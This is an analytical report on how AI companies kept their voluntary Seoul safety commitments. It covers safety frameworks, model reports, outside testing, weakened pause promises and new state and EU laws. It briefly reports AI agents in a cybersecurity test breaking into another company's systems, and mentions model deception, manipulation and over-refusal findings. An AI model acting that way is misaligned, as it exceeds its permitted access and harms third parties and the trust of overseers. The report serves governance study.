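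Companies are unlikely to have independently decided to write the same kind of document in the same month. The timing is therefore better evidence of a pledge's effect than anything in the White House record, where many companies were already doing what they promised. But it is little evidence of an effect on the three leading developers, because Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google also had theirs before they signed.

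The deadline put little pressure on companies once they had missed it. Four of the original signatories still had no framework when it passed, and none of them published one in the rest of 2025.

### What the frameworks contain

METR reviewed the twelve frameworks in both months for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows how many contained each element.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
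|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 10 | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for not deploying a model | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |

The frameworks became slightly more complete over the year, but promises to protect a model are more common than promises to stop. By December 2025, nine of the sixteen original signatories had published conditions for holding back a finished model, and six had published them for halting development. Four of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) have since weakened their promises to pause, as the next section explains.

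Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no thresholds based on what a model can do. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on estimates of risk or on how a company uses its model. Cohere's framework mainly addresses harm to its business customers, such as from insecure code, rather than the severe risks the governments had in mind.

METR recorded which elements each framework contained but did not assess whether they would work. It counted xAI among the companies with conditions for not deploying a model. The Future of Life Institute later concluded that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because the company had no procedure connecting them to deployment decisions.

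Even detailed thresholds leave a lot to judgement. In the frameworks METR reviewed in December, Anthropic's weapons threshold was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. OpenAI's was "meaningful" help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two competent testers could run the same experiment and disagree about whether a model had reached either threshold. The Seoul text required that it "should be possible to assess" whether a company had breached its thresholds, but it did not require that different assessors would reach the same answer.

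Companies have also changed which risks their frameworks cover. During 2025, Anthropic added cyberattacks and Google added harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found tests for manipulation in the reports on Anthropic's and Google's leading models but none in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. The Seoul text allows such changes if the company explains them, so a company can narrow its commitment and still comply.

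### Three disputes over model reports

A framework describes what a company will do in general. The first public disputes were about system cards (also called model cards), the reports a developer publishes on a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company told critics that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They argued that calling a model experimental did not excuse the delay when anyone could use it. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that outside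 testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and published no system card for it. A spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than its o3 model and introduced no new ways of using AI. In May it put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page.

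xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI did not publish the results until 20 August, six weeks after the release. It had also promised to finish its draft safety framework by May. The final version carries the same August date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

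OpenAI has the best defence under the Seoul text, because the commitments covered only models that matched the most advanced ones, and GPT-4.1 arguably did not. Google's defence is weaker. The text set no deadline for a report, so a 22-day wait may not have breached it, but people were using the model during that time without knowing what its tests had found. xAI could not claim that Grok 4 fell outside the commitments, because the company advertised it as the most intelligent model in the world.

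xAI did better with its next model. Its card for Grok 4.1 carries the date of the release, 17 November 2025, and it disclosed an unflattering result: the Future of Life Institute notes that the model scored worse than before on both deception and manipulation.

### How much outsiders can test

Four leading developers agreed at an earlier summit, in Britain in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's institute this access by late April 2024.

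By 2026 the leading American companies had made outside testing fairly routine. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's review, which covers each company's main model in the spring of 2026 and relies partly on the companies' own answers.

| Model | Outside testers before release | Longest continuous access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
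| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | British and American government institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Two to three weeks | Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Google decides what appears in its model card |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Not stated | Not stated |
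| xAI's Grok 4.1 | None named | – | – |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | None | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | None named | – | – |

OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version of the model without its usual training to refuse dangerous requests, which helps testers find out what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. OpenAI and Google pay testers and told the institute that payment never depends on the results. But a tester that depends on a company for access and income may still hesitate to embarrass it.

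The timing of outside tests is another weakness. Outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff were using it widely, whereas Meta completed its outside tests before broad internal use. A test that ends just before public release comes too late if the danger is what the model might do inside the company.

None of the nine companies in the review reported hiring independent experts to check its own safety tests, which is different from letting outsiders run separate tests. An outside tester with three weeks can examine a few dangers, but most of what the public knows about a model still comes from tests that the developer designed, ran and interpreted.

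It is harder to tell whether companies are giving testers less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months for GPT-4, two years earlier, to days for its newest models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation may speed up tests a computer can mark, but it doesn't help much with trials that measure whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task.

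Those slower trials seem to have become rarer. Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for 4.7, and the Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since its report on GPT-5. A company may reasonably skip a trial when a new model is only a small improvement on the last one, but skipping repeatedly is riskier because several small improvements can add up to a large one.

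### When rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when uncertain, while its own models answered more but made more mistakes.

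As the GPT-4.1 result shows, a model can be less capable than frontier models and still have weak safeguards. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card fits the Seoul text, but it did not remove the need for a report.

The exchange is some evidence that a small group of rivals can cooperate as the theory of repeated games predicts, since each company gave the other access in return for the same. But the models were already on sale, so neither company could have delayed the other's release, and either could stop at any time. The arrangement resembled the chief executives' meetings at INPO more than a regulator's licensing process.

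Leading developers now also share some warnings privately. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about exploitable flaws, attempts to break into frontier models, and dangerous new abilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so but, as the Future of Life Institute observes, did not reveal which companies had shared anything or what kinds of incident they had reported.

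Governments can test some models without the developer's help. In July, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, published an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. NIST found that the model may be harder to trick than other downloadable Chinese models, but warned that people who run such models on their own computers can get round the safeguards. Governments can warn the public by testing a downloadable model after its release, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

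### Why companies fell short

A framework takes some staff time to write, but Naver, Cohere and G42 all wrote one with far less money than Google, so the cost of writing does not explain the missing frameworks well. A company might still avoid publishing one because outsiders could then ask whether a new model has crossed its thresholds, and because the tests and safeguards it promises are much more expensive than the document.

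Disbelief in the risks doesn't explain every case either. It fits Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics" by large companies that want rules to keep out smaller rivals. But Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Z.ai still has no framework, even though its leaders appear to take the danger seriously.

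Z.ai may see less need for a safety framework because it already has rules to follow in China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because the country already regulates advanced AI. Chinese developers have also made a separate pledge, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. The regulation and the pledge make Z.ai's missing framework less alarming, but they don't release the company from its voluntary promise.

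Mistral gave Axios a different defence. It argued that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open models, even though their users can add their own safeguards, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair point about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, because Meta published one in February 2025 while it was also releasing open models.

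Speed and vague wording explain more of the problems with system cards. A company that delays a release to finish its report loses days or weeks to its rivals. But xAI and Google both said they had tested their models before release, so they saved only the time needed to write up and check the results. They may also have been reluctant to publish results that critics could use against them. Terms such as "experimental" and "frontier" let companies delay or omit a report without admitting that they had broken a promise.

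The term "free riding" best fits a company that takes credit for signing and then does little, as some chemical firms did with Responsible Care. In 2025, Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned against letting companies benefit from the reputation they gain by making safety promises they don't keep. Yet Mistral and Z.ai don't appear to have lost many customers over their missing frameworks, which suggests that the reputation was not worth much. If buyers don't care whether a developer has a framework, neither signing the commitments nor failing to meet them makes much difference to a company.

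### More detail, but for which reason?

The leading developers have reported more fully since Seoul. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and 2026. Google now publishes a separate report on dangerous abilities alongside its short model cards. Meta, which published little about extreme risks in 2024, rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026.

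A company has also held back a powerful model at least once. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and in June it offered the public a version with more safeguards. The Seoul text calls for this kind of restraint, but Anthropic also had strong reasons of its own, since criminals using Mythos could have harmed its customers and led governments to act against the company.

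Companies disclose more than they did in 2024, even as some promise less about when they will stop, so the voluntary system has not simply decayed. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. American state laws came too late to explain the surge of February 2025, but the later improvements coincided with them, when no Seoul deadline remained.

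## Anthropic's promise to pause and the clauses about competitors

As the leading developers published more about their tests, they also loosened their promises to pause. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and it dropped the promise in February 2026. It has published every version of the policy, so we can trace the changes in between.

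### From emergencies to careless rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. If the company could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

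*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the exceptions to this promise grew. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but the views are their own. The 2023 version of the policy mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Version 2, in October 2024, covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and if it did, it would also press the American government to act.

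The promise therefore had a broad exception for sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. Many people still thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

Anthropic loosened its testing rules over the same period. It had promised to test its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2 of its policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to have tests for each safety level ready by the time it built models at the level below.

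### The safeguards Anthropic could afford

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said the policy had pushed it to develop better filters. It had met the ASL-3 standard alone and "at reasonable costs", and it still promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever other companies do. As with its restrictions on Mythos, Anthropic also had its own reasons to pay for them, including the risk of lawsuits.

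However, Anthropic kept this promise partly by making the standard slightly easier to meet. In the month it introduced ASL-3, it decided that the security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that few employees could steal a model and that dangerous users were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one.

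The higher levels looked much harder. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting models from theft. RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

### Three reasons for dropping the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. ASL-3 is in the first group. Stronger security, meant to stop hackers working for most states, became a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

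One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that its danger thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company had added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking rivals and governments to do the same.

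Another reason was politics. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help coordinate a response. Instead, governments had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress in Washington.

Finally, Anthropic argued that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. Of the three reasons, only this one is directly about collective action. Unclear thresholds, for example, would trouble even a developer with no rivals. The last problem is also partly technical, because persuading rivals to try will not be enough if nobody knows how to stop the best state hackers.

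Anthropic put more emphasis on rivals in the policy itself. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. But it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" and said only that it seemed likely enough to prepare for. The policy still included this concession in July.

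Anthropic therefore dropped its promise to pause before its rivals had forced it to choose. Version 2 of its policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless, so fear of careless rivals cannot fully explain why it needed a new policy.

Williams and Freund also report the justification that the old policy rewarded the company for not admitting how dangerous its models were. If reaching a threshold means paying for very expensive safeguards or pausing, a company has a reason to decide that it is still below that threshold.

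Anthropic was close to facing such a decision. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of it pursuing goals nobody intended. It published a report on this risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic rewrote the rule just as it was about to apply, though the timing doesn't prove a motive.

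### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes three promises in Appendix A that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
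| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The standard for "highly capable" is very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon but didn't meet this standard, it would require ASL-3 protections, but neither promise to delay would apply.

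The appendix also doesn't commit Anthropic to delay if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. However, Anthropic has stated since version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best.

The next table compares Anthropic's position under the two policies.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.4, for highly capable models |
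|---|---|---|
| One is reaching a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | Must have its safeguards ready or pause | No promise to delay |
| All those at the frontier have strong safeguards | Must have its safeguards ready or pause | Must match them or delay |
| None is close behind | Must have its safeguards ready or pause | Must contain the risk or delay |

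The biggest change is to what Anthropic does when it knows too little about its rivals. It used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if a rival was careless. Now, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic may usually know too little, because developers use their newest models internally before outsiders learn much about them.

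Anthropic must meet extra requirements if the risk from the whole industry is high and it goes ahead on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision. These requirements would make the decision more visible but would not prevent it.

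### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta treat rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions:

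1. It must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

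OpenAI's clause is still stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one respect, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place when it can't tell what a rival has done. The fourth condition also limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's scored 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 but no further. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's cut to justify its own, because OpenAI would still have the stronger safeguards. But that cut would be very large, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it increased the overall risk.

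Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and warns that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. An earlier version added that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Under the current version, Google DeepMind may instead consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If an equally capable model has few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. The company can also accept less security than it recommends if this matches the security of similar models. Unlike OpenAI, it does not have to announce that it is relying on such a comparison or keep stronger safeguards than the rival. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework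 v3.1*, an independent review, concludes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

The Frontier Model Forum defends this kind of comparison by pointing out that a fixed safety standard could handicap a developer whose rivals take less care. But small additions to risk can accumulate. If five developers release models one after another and each adds 10 per cent to the existing risk, each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the total by 61 per cent. The next developer's addition would then be compared with that higher level of risk.

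In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with a version that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as "more rigorous". The thresholds in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* include no explicit exception for competitors. If a model reaches the critical level, the instruction is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta will continue only if it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

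Rivals could still affect which level Meta assigns. A model can reach the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta might argue that its model does not qualify if a rival's can do the same. But a model can also be critical because continued development is itself dangerous, regardless of what rivals have released.

### Did all four companies weaken their promises?

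In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, based on public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

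The institute advocates pauses. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt and now urges Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. But we can check the institute's finding against the companies' published policies.

The finding that commitments were "weakened or voided" covers four quite different changes. It is clearly right about Anthropic, which removed its promise. OpenAI added an exception, but its 2025 framework still required it to halt development of a model with critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy gives it considerable room to proceed when rivals are careless. Meta's change is the hardest to classify, because it still makes further development conditional on safeguards.

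Some of the institute's reviewers are harsher, describing the changes as a "moving goalpost" that has undermined safety frameworks generally. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven experts, argues that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy does allow it to proceed when overall risk is high, if it explains why the benefits justify this. Russell's description fits OpenAI's clause less well, because OpenAI may not use the clause if doing so would meaningfully increase overall risk.

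### Free riding, or something else?

Anthropic kept the less burdensome safeguards and turned the more burdensome ones into recommendations. That looks like free riding, but it could also reflect an assurance problem, in which Anthropic would hold back if it were sure that its rivals would too. Or Anthropic might sincerely believe that pausing alone would do harm.

| Explanation | If all rivals held back | If some rivals did not |
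|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Anthropic would carry on and enjoy the benefit | It would carry on |
| Assurance problem | It would hold back | It would carry on, because pausing would cost it a lot and achieve little |
| Pausing alone does harm | It would hold back | It would carry on, even if a pause cost it nothing |

We could rule out free riding only by seeing what Anthropic does when all its rivals hold back, which has not happened. Its promise to match careful competitors is some evidence against free riding, because a free rider would not want to be bound by it. But Anthropic has not yet had to give anything up to keep that promise. The other two explanations predict the same behaviour and differ only in motive, so even a full record of the company's decisions might not show which is right.

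The belief that a company does harm by pausing alone is convenient for Anthropic, though that doesn't make it wrong. It depends on the assumptions that rivals would carry on regardless and that Anthropic's safety research outweighs the danger its models add. Williams and Freund question the first assumption, arguing that a pause would be a credible signal of serious risk and might persuade governments and other companies to act. Another problem is that if all five leading developers believe they are more careful than the others, each can conclude that it would be irresponsible to stop.

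OpenAI has since shown that a developer will sometimes pause without waiting for its rivals. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind for longer. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

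OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

OpenAI's pause is evidence against the idea that no developer can risk stopping alone. But it was short, and OpenAI had a strong private reason for it, because its agents had just caused an embarrassing breach. A company might accept a few weeks' delay to fix a problem like that and still refuse to stop for a year to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people.

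### When every developer waits for proof

Conditional promises can fail even if every developer is sincere. Suppose five developers each promise to delay a dangerous model if there is strong evidence that the other four are doing the same. They all keep their promises if all five delay, but also if none does, because then nobody's condition has been met.

Poor evidence makes the second outcome more likely because doubts about each rival add up. Suppose a developer will delay only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that all four of its rivals are holding back. If it treats each rival's choice as independent, it must be more than 97 per cent sure of each one. If it is only 80 per cent sure of each, it is 41 per cent sure of all four, so it carries on. The others do the same, even though all of them were willing to delay.

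AI developers would struggle to reach 97 per cent. They can see each other's public releases, but not training runs or models that rivals use only internally. Judging whether a rival's safeguards work is harder still. Anthropic admits in its appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

A developer also can't simply rely on what its rivals say about their own safeguards. If Anthropic believed a rival's safeguards were strong, it might have to delay its own model to match them, so the rival would gain by exaggerating.

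Conditional promises can work when the parties can observe one another, as in the repeated games described earlier. When they can't, much depends on what a developer must do while it is unsure about its rivals. Under its clause, OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless. If all five developers followed that rule, uncertainty alone would not lead any of them to cut safeguards. But a careful developer could then lose ground to a rival whose carelessness it could not prove, and Anthropic will no longer promise to take that risk.

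An outside body could provide the missing evidence. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether each case is good enough. But it promises to get an outside review itself only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

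Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had if it could not make a model safe enough. It could pause and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and disclose more, which Williams and Freund prefer because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

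They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It now publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months, including the risk from some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. The goals are not binding, but they are more specific than the old promises about higher safety levels, which Anthropic had never fully defined.

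Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a similar defence. As Williams and Freund summarise it, he acknowledges that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. He stresses how much effort even ASL-3 took, and doubts that governments will regulate strongly enough to solve the problem.

Williams and Freund still have objections. They think that without its promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, because admitting the danger in a report will attract less attention than breaking the promise would have. They are less worried about this than other critics are, since they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the risk reports.

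They think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would have cost much or depended on a rival, so it is hard to blame a collective action problem for their absence.

Other critics dispute Karnofsky's word "implied" and argue that the original promise was firmer than Anthropic now suggests. If they are right, people have less reason to believe the promises that replaced it. Williams and Freund accept that some people have lost trust in the company, and think it can regain that trust only by keeping its new promises.

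Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. Legal requirements are already changing what companies put in writing. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. In it, the company says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. That passage makes no exception for when rivals are careless, although OpenAI still judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

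## Turning AI pledges into law in California, New York and the EU

California, New York and the European Union have each made some voluntary AI safety commitments compulsory. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for developers began in August 2025, and its executive, the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's law as an attempt to make years of corporate promises enforceable.

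### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group can still be subject to these duties.

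The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's danger thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it protects model weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. The developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

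A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk tests and their results by the day it releases a new frontier model. The Seoul commitments had no such deadline. Under SB 53, xAI could not lawfully have waited six weeks to publish its results for Grok 4. Google might still have defended its 22-day delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had called the model experimental and the law exempts releases made mainly to evaluate a model.

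Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also regularly send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the state, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

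California's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all developers reported enough. SB 53 binds large developers whether or not they signed a pledge, so they can't free ride by refusing to sign. But a company that trains a frontier model doesn't need a framework if its annual revenue is below $500 million. Mistral and Z.ai, which never published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, probably both earned less than that in 2025. Smaller companies must still report critical incidents, but their public reports on a model need only contain basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses.

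### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. The amendments also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

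Large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

The biggest difference may be who can add to the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules as well as enforce them. The department could therefore make the requirements more detailed without a new law.

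### A voluntary code on top of European law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

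The EU AI Act leaves out most of the detail. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the act either way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

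A signatory can use the code to show that it is complying, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign has to show another way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions. By refusing to sign, Meta gained some freedom over how to comply, but it did not avoid the safety work that its rivals had accepted. An ordinary pledge places no duties on companies that don't sign it.

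The code also applies to Mistral. It requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission, although they don't have to publish all of it.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

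### What a breach costs

A penalty deters a breach only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain from the breach, as the earlier section on theory showed. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $500 million earns in about 18 hours. The table compares the maximum penalties with a week's revenue for developers of three sizes.

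| Annual revenue | One week's revenue | California, per violation | New York, after a first violation | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $9.6 million | $1 million | $3 million | €15 million |
| $5 billion | $96 million | $1 million | $3 million | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $962 million | $1 million | $3 million | $1.5 billion |

Suppose a developer can release a model a week early by skipping tests its framework requires, and earn an extra $5 million in profit. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the penalty must be at least $10 million to deter the breach. At the same chance of detection, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter it only if the gain were $500,000 or less. The state might count several violations in one release, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

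The same penalty works better for enforcing paperwork requirements. If a report on a model costs $100,000 to write, a 10 per cent chance of paying the maximum penalty is enough to make writing it worthwhile. But an embarrassing report may also drive customers away, which adds to its cost.

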